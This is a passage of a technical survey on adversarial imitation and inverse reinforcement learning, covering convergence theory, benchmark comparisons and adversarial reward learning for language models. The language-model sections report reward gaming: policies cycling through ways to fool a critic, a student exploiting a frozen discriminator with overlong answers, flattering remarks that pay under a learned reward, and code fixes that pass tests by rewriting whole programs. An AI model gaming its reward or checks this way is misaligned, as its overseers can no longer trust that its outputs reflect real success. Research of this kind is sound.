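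This is the same as an ordinary gradient step of size 4. More generally, Zeng and colleagues prove that the gradient of the likelihood cannot change faster than a certain rate. With exact policies, plain gradient ascent therefore improves the likelihood at every step if the step size is at most one over that rate. Chen and colleagues (2025) also assume exact policies, so their claim that gradient steps cannot guarantee improvement does not hold when the reward is smooth.

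### PIRO in practice

The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), changes most of what the theorem depends on. It replaces C with a coefficient that it adjusts during training to keep the reward change near a target. It measures that change as the root of the summed squares over sampled pairs instead of the maximum over all pairs. It gets the policy from a limited amount of soft actor-critic training.

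On CartPole, the adjusted coefficient gave an average return of 313.6, compared with 19.1 for the theoretical value of C. CartPole gives one point per step, so with the theoretical value the pole fell after about 19 steps on average, which is roughly what random actions achieve.

Chen and colleagues (2025) compared PIRO with 12 other methods on nine simulated tasks, with five runs each. Every task had a single expert recording except the hand task, which had ten:

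| Task | Expert | PIRO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,536 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 |
| Ant in a small maze | 35.6 | 25.7 | 11.9 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 26.9 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | 254 | 44 |

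PIRO had the best average on every task except the hopper, where GAIL did better. On the other four locomotion tasks, Zeng and colleagues' method came second. PIRO's learning curves were generally steadier than the other methods', though they fluctuated in the mazes. PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, about the same as Zeng and colleagues' method, while GAIL took 3 to 14.

The proximal penalty probably did not cause these gains. The reported settings specify one reward gradient step per iteration. At that step the new reward still equals the old one, so the penalty is zero and its slope is undefined. The penalty could restrain later steps within an iteration, but these settings include none. A test that removed only the penalty would show whether it caused the gains.

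### The theorems side by side

T and K count the rounds of training.

| Theorem | Setting | Main assumptions | Rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2020) | GAIL, reward linear in fixed features | Expert data that mix quickly, bounded features | Sublinear | Some iterate is nearly stationary |
| Cai and colleagues | GAIL, linear system with quadratic cost | Stable start, strongly convex penalty, tiny steps | Constant factor per step | Last iterate reaches the unique solution |
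| Guan and colleagues | GAIL, finite states and actions | Strong concavity in the reward, sufficient mixing | 1/√T, or about 1/T in one case | Global optimum of the penalized game |
| Zeng and colleagues | Maximum likelihood, single loop | Exact policy evaluation, smooth reward, mixing | 1/√K for the squared gradient | Nearly stationary on average, globally optimal for linear rewards |
| Park | Maximum likelihood, stored data | Each round is a contraction | Constant factor per round | Unique fixed point |
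| Mao and colleagues | Learner interacts with the expert | Very smooth rewards, strongly convex inner problem | 1/√K for the squared hypergradient | Nearly stationary on average |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | TRRO, finite actions | Exactly optimal policies, bounded rewards | None | Likelihood never falls |

### Why a general theorem is unlikely

Each of these theorems needs special structure, and there is reason to think this is unavoidable. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2021) proves that finding even an approximate local solution is PPAD-complete for smooth minimax problems that are neither convex for one player nor concave for the other. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, and researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm exists for such problems. The paper also proves that a method that can only query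 the objective's values and gradients may need exponentially many queries. In ordinary minimization, gradient descent can find an approximate stationary point without exponentially many queries.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and its hard examples have constraints that link the two players' choices. A policy and a reward usually have separate constraints, so the theorem does not prove that reward learning is hard. It does suggest that convergence proofs must use something specific to reward learning, as Guan and colleagues do.

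It is also unclear what kind of point such a general theorem should prove convergence to. Jin and colleagues propose the local minimax point, where the second player is at a local maximum and the first player cannot lower the objective with a small move once the second player makes its best nearby reply.

The earlier game f = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2 has a local minimax point at zero. This point is not an equilibrium of simultaneous play, because x could lower the objective by moving if y stayed at zero. Although local minimax is a weaker condition than equilibrium, Jin and colleagues show that some games have no local minimax point and that a global solution need not be a local minimax point.

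Strong concavity in the reward removes this difficulty. The reward player then has exactly one best response to each policy, and the local minimax points are the local minima of the policy's worst-case objective.

### The assumptions in deep-learning practice

The assumption of exact inner solutions fails most plainly. TRRO requires an optimal policy at every reward update. Zeng and colleagues require only one policy improvement per round, but it must use exact values, which their own experiments replace with a neural network's estimates. As in the commuter example, the resulting gradient error can be large even when the policy looks fully trained.

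Linear rewards are realistic only if the features are fixed, as when training adjusts only the last layer of a network. A penalty on large weights can make a full network's objective strongly concave, but the penalty must be stronger than any opposing curvature in the network. That curvature can be as large as 2/(1 − γ) times the maximum curvature of the reward in its parameters, or 200 times at γ = 0.99. Ordinary weight decay is usually far too weak to guarantee strong concavity.

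Sufficient exploration is easier to arrange. Several theorems assume that, under every policy, the starting state eventually stops affecting which states are visited. The lorry example violates this assumption, because a car on the clear road never gets back behind the lorry. Restarting the task at random times fixes this, and Guan and colleagues do so in their sampling.

Forgetting the starting point does not guarantee that a policy covers every state. A policy gradient carries no information about states that the policy never visits, and a nearly deterministic policy rarely tries other actions. An update to a tabular policy can correct one state without affecting the others, but in a neural network the states share weights, so an improvement in one state can undo an improvement in another.

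The expert's recordings are also incomplete, and better optimization cannot fix that. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) study how well adversarial imitation does with N recordings of a task with S states and H steps. They assume a reward of at most one unit per step and use a version of the game based on total variation distance. In the worst case, the return gap is of order H√(S/N), up to a maximum of H.

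The gap is much smaller when a wrong action leads to a bad state that the agent can't leave, as when a robot falls over and can't get up. It is then of order √(S/N) and at most about 1, however long the task lasts. In such tasks, matching the states the expert visits later reveals the right action even in earlier states that the recordings missed. This helps explain how GAIL can learn to walk for 1,000 steps from a single recording. But the result applies to the game's solution in small tabular problems, and training must still find that solution.

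Practitioners could in principle take steps as small as the proofs require, but they rarely do. The required step sizes depend on constants that are unknown for neural networks. Where the step sizes can be calculated, as for the linear system and CartPole, they are too small to be useful. PIRO's experiments used an ordinary reward learning rate of 0.0001 on most tasks, with no calculation to show that it was small enough. The good results in these experiments are evidence for the algorithm as implemented, but the theorem does not explain them.

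## Large comparisons of adversarial and non-adversarial methods

Most of the experiments so far come from papers that propose a new method, and researchers have little reason to tune rival methods as carefully as their own. The failures these papers report could be general or could come from badly chosen settings. Large comparisons help distinguish the two because they vary the settings systematically or give every method the same tuning budget.

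### Half a million trained agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, built one adversarial imitation program with more than 50 adjustable choices and used it to train over 500,000 agents. They drew settings at random for more than 120,000 agents, dropped the clearly bad options, and drew again for over 250,000 more. Five tasks used simulated walking and running robots, and three used a robot hand that had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. Trained programs supplied demonstrations for all eight. The door and hammer tasks also had demonstrations recorded from people, and these counted as separate tasks, for a total of ten.

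An agent's score was its average return over ten evaluations spread across training. For each option, Orsini and colleagues report the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly the score a user could expect from trying 13 random settings and keeping the best. The results therefore describe a tuned system and give little indication of how often an untuned one fails.

Regularizing the discriminator mattered mainly on the harder tasks. Spectral normalization was best overall, and dropout, weight decay and the gradient penalty were nearly as good. On the half-cheetah, hopper, walker and ant, tuned agents did very well without any explicit regularizer. Blondé and colleagues had concluded from experiments on the same four robots that limiting the discriminator's slope was necessary, but they had kept all other settings fixed.

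The discriminator's learning rate may explain the disagreement. Without a regularizer, the best rate was 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such a low rate itself acts as a regularizer. Someone who tested regularizers only at an ordinary learning rate could easily conclude that they are necessary.

FAIRL's reward function did much worse than the others, mostly when the policy learned from stored data. When the implementation handled absorbing states, AIRL's reward function did best on every task with synthetic demonstrations. Without that handling, GAIL's reward function had a large advantage on tasks where episodes vary in length, because it rewards the agent for staying alive.

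The policy algorithm mainly affected how much experience training needed. SAC and two other off-policy algorithms performed about equally well, and all three needed far less experience than PPO. Rescaling the inputs to a standard range often changed the score more than the choice of reward function or policy algorithm did, helping on some tasks and hurting on others. Starting from a cloned policy barely helped, because the untrained critic and discriminator quickly made that policy worse.

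### Demonstrations from people

Some of these rankings changed when the demonstrations came from people. GAIL's reward did better than AIRL's, and the discriminator worked better when it received states without actions. It also needed more regularization, a smaller network and a lower learning rate, presumably because a discriminator can easily memorize one person's quirks.

People pause to think, and they don't always act the same way in the same situation. In these recordings they also decided when the task was finished, but the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this favours GAIL's reward. The Jensen–Shannon divergence behind it can never exceed log 2, while the reverse KL divergence behind AIRL's reward becomes infinite if the policy visits a single state that the expert never visits.

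The evidence covers only two tasks, and some of the hammer recordings were probably failed attempts. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the robot results in earlier sections, most of which used synthetic demonstrations.

### SQIL: a reward of one or zero

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) takes a more radical approach to instability by removing the adversarial game and replacing the learned reward with fixed ones. The method, soft Q imitation learning, gives each recorded expert step a reward of 1 and each of the learner's steps a reward of 0. It then trains a Q-function, which estimates the total reward that follows each action, on batches with equal numbers of both. The policy picks actions with probability proportional to exp Q. There is no discriminator to train, and the rewards cannot explode or be extrapolated wildly by a network.

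However, the label depends on who took the step. If the expert and the learner take the same action in the same state, the Q-function receives both labels and learns from their average. This average is the expert's share of the samples, which equals the output D of an ideal discriminator. For a learner who overtakes at every second step behind the lorry, the effective reward is 0.69 for waiting and 0.43 for the other two state-action pairs, the same values as D in the GAIL example. As the learner improves, all three values approach one half.

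SQIL therefore avoids the errors of a trained discriminator, but the policy still changes the reward it learns from. The method also does not produce a reward function that a user could keep. Reddy and colleagues found it competitive with GAIL on seven tasks, four of which used image observations. They acknowledge that the reward for imitating the expert decays, but report that this does no harm if training stops once the Q-function's error reaches its minimum.

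### IQ-Learn: one function for both players

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, keep the learned reward but express both players through one Q-function. With V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), any Q defines a policy and a reward:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),  r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

This policy is exactly optimal for this reward with the entropy bonus, so the inner problem needs no training. What remains is a single maximization:

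max over Q:  J(expert, r) − V(start) − penalty(r)

V(start) is the highest total reward, including the bonus, that any policy can reach under r, so the first two terms are the familiar return gap. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in Q, so training does not cycle if Q has a separate value for each state-action pair and the steps are small enough. This guarantee does not hold for a neural network, because the objective is not concave in the network's weights.

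The closed form also requires a sum over all actions. For continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, Garg and colleagues train a separate policy with SAC, which reintroduces an inner problem that is only partly solved. Recovering the reward r from Q requires a model of the environment because r contains an average over next states.

Even with such a model, the shaping ambiguity remains. Suppose both Q-values behind the lorry rise by 1. The policy stays the same, but the implied reward rises by 0.2 for waiting (1 minus the discounted rise of 0.8 in the next state's value) and by 1 for overtaking. The commuter's total rises by 1.875 × 0.2 + 0.625 × 1 = 1. V(start) also rises by 1, so the two changes cancel.

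Kang proves that this invariance holds in general and concludes that only the penalty determines which of the shaped rewards is learned. Since a reward close to zero reproduces the commuter's habits, a penalty on large rewards would favour a reward like that, regardless of what the commuter wanted. Garg and colleagues, however, found strong correlations between learned and true rewards on their benchmarks. On Atari games, they report scores three to seven times those of earlier methods, using a third of the experience.

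### Instability without a discriminator

Later work found that removing the discriminator did not remove the instability. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) say that methods like IQ-Learn generally need a penalty on the implied reward to be stable and often mishandle absorbing states.

In IQ-Learn's theory, the penalty covers only the expert's data, so the best reward can fall towards minus infinity where the learner goes and the expert never does. LS-IQ applies a squared penalty to an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's data. For a fixed policy, the best reward is then (2D − 1)/α, where D is again the ideal discriminator's output and α is the strength of the penalty. This reward always lies between −1/α and 1/α.

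Al-Hafez and colleagues report that LS-IQ outperformed earlier methods, especially on tasks with absorbing states. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ to fly drones by camera, and its flights often end at a goal or in a collision. It reports that estimating the value of these end states from the network's own predictions still often causes instability.

### A recommendation that reversed

*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021), by Kai Arulkumaran and Dan Ogawa Lillrank, compared several methods under equal conditions, giving each 20 automatic tuning runs and a final test with five random seeds. Its main recommendation, to consider non-adversarial methods, rested largely on one such method, GMMIL, which compares the learner's data with the expert's through a fixed similarity measure instead of a trained discriminator. The comparison did not include SQIL or IQ-Learn, and its PPO-based policy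 training was weak.

The revised version, which Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank published in 2024, reversed the result. It trained all the policies with SAC and raised the budget to 30 tuning runs and ten seeds. A single group of settings had to work on all four robots. These are average final returns with 5 and 25 demonstrations:

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
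| GAIL, 5 | 5,439 | 11,239 | 3,518 | 5,110 |
| PWIL, 5 | 3,168 | 10,776 | 3,530 | 3,679 |
| AdRIL, 5 | 1,192 | 37 | 3,584 | 169 |
| GMMIL, 5 | 575 | 300 | 820 | 60 |
| Behavioural cloning, 5 | 588 | 52 | 701 | 909 |
| GAIL, 25 | 5,558 | 11,392 | 3,468 | 5,056 |
| PWIL, 25 | 5,040 | 10,786 | 3,418 | 3,855 |
| AdRIL, 25 | 5,246 | 11,244 | 3,580 | 4,963 |
| GMMIL, 25 | −8 | 620 | 855 | 13 |
| Behavioural cloning, 25 | 4,698 | 5,551 | 3,272 | 4,956 |

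PWIL rewards the learner for staying close to the recorded steps. AdRIL, which Swamy and colleagues derived from their game, extends SQIL by giving a negative reward to steps from older policies. With five demonstrations, the tuner switched this extension off, which means those results are in effect a test of SQIL. The method did very well on the hopper but failed on the half-cheetah and the walker. With 25 demonstrations and the extension on, AdRIL matched GAIL, though its policy could collapse with the wrong update frequency.

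GMMIL went from being the most reliable method to nearly failing when the policy algorithm changed. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank had trained the original version successfully with an on-policy algorithm, and they suspect a fundamental problem with moving to stored data. The stability of an imitation method evidently depends on the policy algorithm as well as the reward.

The tuning was also unequal, even though each method had the same budget. GAIL's tuning options drew on Orsini and colleagues' study of half a million trained agents, so its 30 further runs built on those results. No other method in the table had that advantage. The result is strong evidence that GAIL can be made reliable on these robots, but weaker evidence that the adversarial approach is better in itself.

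### Explicit dual ascent

Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to the classical double loop, in which each reward step uses an optimal policy. Their method, TRIRL, avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem each time:

1. Take a large trial step on the reward, r̃ = (1 − ε)r + εβ log(ρ_E/ρ_π), where ε sets the step size and β weights the match to the expert against the entropy bonus.
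2. Improve the policy on r̃, but limit how far it moves from the old policy. Let η be the multiplier on this limit.
3. Go back to the old reward and repeat the first step with ε/(1 + η) in place of ε.

The new policy is exactly optimal for the corrected reward, though not for the trial reward. In the problem with two actions, suppose the reward for going left is zero and the policy goes left half the time. The trial step raises the reward to 1, for which the best policy goes left 73 percent of the time. With η = 4, the limit holds the policy at 55 percent. That policy is optimal for a reward of 0.2, so the correction sets the reward to 0.2. TRIRL restricts the change in the policy and then adjusts the reward to fit, whereas PIRO restricts the change in the reward.

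Diwan and colleagues prove that each round moves the reward in a direction that improves the objective. This guarantees progress only if the step is small enough, although they claim that every round improves the objective. The proof also assumes exact occupancy ratios and exact policy updates. The practical version estimates the ratio with a discriminator and trains the policy with PPO, and they acknowledge that the guarantee does not carry over perfectly.

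The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, with 20 seeds each and separate tuning for every method and task. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1, TRIRL scored 0.79, GAIL 0.33, LS-IQ 0.18, AIRL 0.17, AMP 0.12 and NEAR, which learns a fixed reward in advance, 0.10. LS-IQ and NEAR did worse than GAIL even though they are non-adversarial. Giving GAIL the same limit on policy updates as TRIRL did not close the gap with TRIRL. On the ant task, TRIRL stayed stable regardless of the number of discriminator steps, while GAIL was very sensitive to it.

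Differences between the experiments help explain why GAIL's 0.33 seems inconsistent with the table above. Diwan and colleagues trained GAIL with PPO and the reward log D for tens of millions of steps. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank used SAC for one million steps and tuned over several rewards and regularizers. Diwan and colleagues also included harder robots, such as a humanoid that learns from motion capture. LS-IQ was also at a disadvantage because it relies on SAC, which adapts poorly to the thousands of parallel simulations in Diwan and colleagues' setup. However, a slower version without parallel simulation performed about the same.

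They also froze each learned reward and trained new policies on it:

| Task and method | Joint training | New policy | New policy, changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, TRIRL | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Maze, AIRL | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Ant, TRIRL | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Ant, AIRL | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half-cheetah, TRIRL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 (headwind) |
| Half-cheetah, AIRL | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 (headwind) |
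| Hopper, TRIRL | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Hopper, AIRL | 0.68 | 0.12 | not tested |

On the hopper, AIRL learned a better policy than TRIRL during joint training but a much worse reward. TRIRL's reward was a linear function of learned features in this test, which may account for part of its lead. TRIRL's score still dropped from 0.91 to 0.63 on the ant, so its rewards are much more reusable than AIRL's but not fully reusable.

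### Healthy losses and poor play

The GAIL run in *KlaskTron-IL* shows that training curves can be misleading. Its discriminator loss of about 0.68 would be expected if the policy had nearly matched the expert, yet the agent sat passively near the centre of the board. In self-play it scored 0.116 goals per episode, about the same as behavioural cloning at 0.102, and steered its own peg into a goal in 20 percent of episodes, compared with 16 percent for cloning.

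The discriminator had still learned that experts keep the peg near the ball, but its output D stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 when the experimenters varied only this distance. With GAIL's usual reward, the best and worst positions differ in reward by 0.05.

*KlaskTron-IL* warns against treating this narrow range as the cause of the poor play. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while GAIL's policy could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65 percent of steps. The discriminator might therefore have separated the two by speed alone. The test of peg distance shows what the discriminator responded to, but not why the policy failed. The reported error bars come from repeated games with one trained policy, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

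The speed difference is a further reason to distrust the healthy-looking loss. A simple threshold on speed would have identified almost all of the final policy's actions, so an ideal discriminator would have been nearly perfect. This one was only 55 to 60 percent accurate, possibly in part because a rule froze it whenever its accuracy on the policy's data exceeded 75 percent.

### How evaluation can hide instability

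Tuning clearly prevents many of the failures on standard robots, but both large comparisons used the true reward to choose settings, and that reward is missing in the situations where people need imitation. The learned reward is a poor substitute. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank saw it rise during failed runs, as it should in successful ones, and found the Q-values no more informative. Swamy and colleagues report that AdVIL, their adversarial method for learning from recordings alone, can collapse if it trains for too long, and that large, sudden swings in the policy's loss are a usable warning sign.

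Small numbers of seeds can hide failures. If one run in five collapses, the chance of seeing no collapse is 33 percent with five seeds but only 1 percent with 20. *KlaskTron-IL* reports an example from ordinary reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, where two of five runs learned to put their own peg in the goal. In another of its experiments, pretraining had a harmful effect with a single seed, but the effect disappeared with more seeds and a different opponent.

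The choice of average can also hide collapsed runs. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank report interquartile means, as do Diwan and colleagues. These discard the best and worst quarters of the results, which makes rankings less sensitive to luck, but two collapsed runs out of ten would hardly affect the score. Diwan and colleagues partly address this by plotting every seed for the ant task.

Fixed-length episodes, as in DAIL's robot tests, remove the bias towards surviving, but a benchmark with only fixed-length episodes cannot reveal the problems with end states that LS-IQ and *RAPID* describe.

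Reporting the best checkpoint instead of the last can favour the less stable method. If a policy's return fluctuates around 70 percent of the expert's with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 30 independent checkpoints will average about 90 percent. A steadier method with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2 points would average about 74 percent. Orsini and colleagues' average over training avoids this inflation, but an agent that matches the expert in nine evaluations and collapses in the tenth still scores 0.9. The final returns reported by Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank are closest to the performance a user gets when training stops.

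## Adversarial reward learning with language models

By 2025, developers were training language models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, such as a program that compares an answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. Most writing and analysis tasks have no such checker, but they have many expert answers. A model can copy those answers, but they rarely include the reasoning behind them. The likelihood of an expert answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many chains to compute this sum. Adversarial reward learning avoids the sum because it needs only samples. The policy produces some reasoning and an answer, and a discriminator compares the answer with the expert's.

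### Text generation as a decision process

The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The expert may be a person or a stronger model, and the discriminator is usually also a language model. Most methods give one reward for the complete answer, which turns each prompt into a one-state problem with an enormous number of actions.

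The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Subtracting the average removes a problem seen in robotics, where the sign of the reward can favour long or short episodes. But standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so two answers with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 are scored −1 and +1, the same as answers with rewards of 0 and 1. Nearly equal rewards therefore produce a noisy update instead of almost none. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) addresses this step by recalibrating the spread of rewards within a group.

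Training usually also penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. The best policy for a reward r then picks answer a to question q with probability proportional to

π_ref(a|q) · exp(r(a, q)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. This is the entropy-bonus solution again, weighted by the starting model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the joint problem as ordinary fine-tuning on expert answers with one added constraint: the policy must be optimal for some reward. The gradient for the reward is once more a difference of two averages, over expert answers and policy answers.

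### RARO

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, November 2025; ICML 2026) starts from this gradient. Its method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), calls the discriminator a critic and uses the probability that the critic labels an answer "expert" as the reward. The gradient then becomes an ordinary policy gradient for the critic, with a reward of 1 for each correct label. The policy and the critic can therefore both train with GRPO, and the critic can write out its reasoning before choosing a label. RARO uses the current policy in place of the exact best response.

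The final algorithm departs from this derivation. The critic sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer side by side, and either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. These are the rewards on the mathematical tasks:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

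The critic does best by declaring a tie whenever its chance of being right is below 55 percent. Without this option, it would have to guess between equally good answers, and the policy's reward for them would be random. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how an environment responds, reports that a reward based on forced pairwise choices barely converged. The verdicts were unreliable whenever the model's output was nearly identical to the environment's actual response.

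RARO trains one language model as both the policy and the critic, and each update combines the two losses. Half of the critic's pairs come from the current policy and half from a replay buffer of all the policy's past answers.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (1.5B to 7B). Countdown asks for an expression that combines four numbers into 24, and DeepMath is a large collection of mathematics problems. For poetry, GPT-5 compared each poem with a human one written for the same theme, and the figure is the percentage of wins:

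| Task and model size | Best rival without a checker | RARO | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

On DeepMath at 7B, the untrained model scored 44.2 percent, so RARO achieved about 60 percent of the improvement that a checker gave. Each training step took 15 to 32 percent longer than with a checker, and on Countdown RARO also needed more steps. The critic was still useful at the end of training, when an ideal GAIL discriminator would not be. Using the critic to choose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the 7B model's DeepMath score from 57.8 to 68.4 percent.

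The DeepMath demonstrations are the known final answers, so a critic that declares a tie when two answers match is in effect using an answer key. In the 1.5B run, however, the critic declared ties about 70 percent of the time, while the policy solved only 41 percent of the test problems, so it probably accepted many wrong answers as ties.

### What breaks when a part is missing

Cai and colleagues (2025) removed one component at a time from the 1.5B DeepMath run:

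| Version | Accuracy | Failure during training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% | none described |
| No tie option | 38.6% | none described |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% | policy's reward varies widely |
| Critic does not write out its reasoning | 35.9% | critic always declares a tie |
| No replay | 35.4% | severe oscillation, then constant ties |

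Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, estimated by resampling the test problems rather than repeating the training runs. The drop from separating the two models could easily be due to chance. The drop without replay is more convincing, and it leaves RARO level with copying the expert's answers (35.7 percent). The derivation supports only the version that judges one answer at a time.

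The rewards have a built-in degenerate solution in which the critic always declares a tie. A critic that is right less than 55 percent of the time earns more this way. The policy then gets a reward of 0.6 for every answer, so it has nothing to learn from.

Without replay, the policy cycled through a fixed set of ways to fool the critic. After about 300 steps, the critic's own reward began to fluctuate severely, and eventually it too output only ties.

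On poetry, the rewards and the validation score oscillated even with every component in place, although the validation score trended upward. Cai and colleagues leave open whether this reflects harmful instability or the fact that many different poems can be equally good. The settings may have contributed, because the critic received only 0.5 for declaring a tie on poetry. Guessing between two indistinguishable poems earns the same on average, so the reward did not favor declaring a tie over guessing.

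Some declines in performance are not caused by the adversarial game. The 3B model got worse on Countdown as training went on, but it also got worse when trained with a real checker.

### Why an abandoned trick comes back

The cycling resembles the rotation in minimax games, but forgetting makes it worse. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that the ideal score from pairwise comparisons is

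log(expert's probability of the answer / its probability among the discriminator's negative examples)

plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Suppose the expert ends 1 percent of answers with a flattering remark and the policy does so half the time. Leaving out the constant, the score for such answers is log(0.01/0.5), or −3.9. The policy drops the habit until only 0.1 percent of its answers have it. The score is now log(0.01/0.001), or +2.3, so the trick pays again. Small policy steps would settle at 1 percent, but large ones overshoot and the cycle restarts. A real discriminator also stops seeing examples of the trick and may no longer recognize it.

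If half the negative examples come from the period when the policy used the remark half the time, the score stays at about −3.2. Including these older examples biases the reward, giving the policy a reason to use the remark even less often than the expert does. Ma and colleagues limit this bias by keeping only recent answers. They also prove that replay makes the learned reward more accurate, but they assume that it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it adds, which is nearly what they set out to prove.

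They tested replay on distillation, where a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one. Two students, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, learned to imitate GPT-5 Chat. Replayed samples made up half of each discriminator batch, and the batch size stayed the same. The students scored 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher with replay than without it. The discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once with replay, compared with six times without it.

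That gain is much smaller than RARO's, probably because the baseline was already fairly stable. Ye, Dong and colleagues introduced the baseline in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) and ran it for thousands of steps without replay. When they froze the discriminator instead, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Joint training therefore prevents the student from exploiting a fixed reward, but it risks instability.

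Their ablations show that warm-up matters. A 7B student scored 50.8 on a test graded by GPT-4o when both it and the discriminator were warmed up on the teacher's answers. It scored 49.7 without its own warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's, which is slightly below the 49.2 it reached by simply training to copy the teacher's answers. They attribute the drop without student warm-up to the discriminator telling the student's answers from the teacher's too easily early in training, the same saturation problem seen in robotics.

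### Scoring individual tokens

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the expert's written reasoning as well as the answers. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a discriminator that can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one, and uses AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D). More frequent scores might be expected to help, because they could identify the step that went wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a 7B model gave the opposite result:

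| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copying the expert's reasoning | 70.1% |
| Reward at the last token | 85.8% |
| Reward at every fifteenth token | 78.8% |
| Reward at every token | 38.4% |
| Automatic checker | 89.0% |

Scoring only the last token worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The paper attributes this to token-level training amplifying the discriminator's mistakes. Another possible reason is that the method averages the token scores over the answer and applies that average to every token, so the policy gets no signal about which step was bad. The average also includes scores given after only a few words, when it is too early to tell whether the answer will be right.

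R-AIRL uses replay, three discriminator steps per policy step, and 250 warm-up steps for the discriminator. It also clips extreme rewards, but this made little difference to a 3B model, which scored between 52 and 58 percent with various limits and 58 percent with none. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably already keeps huge rewards from causing huge updates.

The labels mattered far more. If every expert text is labeled positive and every policy text negative, the discriminator can rely on style. R-AIRL therefore also labels a policy's text positive when the text's final answer agrees with the expert's. In a test with another 3B model, this raised accuracy from 31 to 56 percent. Adding expert texts with deliberately inserted errors as negatives left accuracy at 56 to 58 percent but made the reward better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

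Each GSM8K problem has one correct answer, so checking whether an answer agrees with the expert's also checks whether it is correct. This check produced the largest improvement in the ablations, although the paper describes the method as free of external verifiers.

The frozen reward could also be reused to rank answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, and rewards learned on one dataset helped on the others. This is an easier test than training a new policy on the frozen reward, because the policy cannot learn to exploit the reward's errors.

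### Training the discriminator only on answers that pass

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, make the check explicit. Their method, VARL, is for tasks whose checker misses some flaws, such as a bug fix that passes its tests by rewriting the whole program. The policy's reward is D if the answer passes and zero if it fails. The discriminator trains only on passing answers, so it can't tell the two sources apart by obvious mistakes.

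VARL warms up the discriminator for 20 steps and then updates it only while its accuracy is below 80 percent. Half of the discriminator's policy examples are recent, and the rest are sampled at random from all earlier passing answers. The reward D lies between 0 and 1, and an ideal discriminator gives SQIL's effective reward from the previous section.

On bug fixing, VARL raised a 7B model's accuracy from 50 to 65 percent while keeping its edits about as small as human ones. Training with the checker alone gave similar accuracy but much larger edits. Training with the discriminator alone kept edits small but did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the style of a fix is easier to learn from examples than its correctness.

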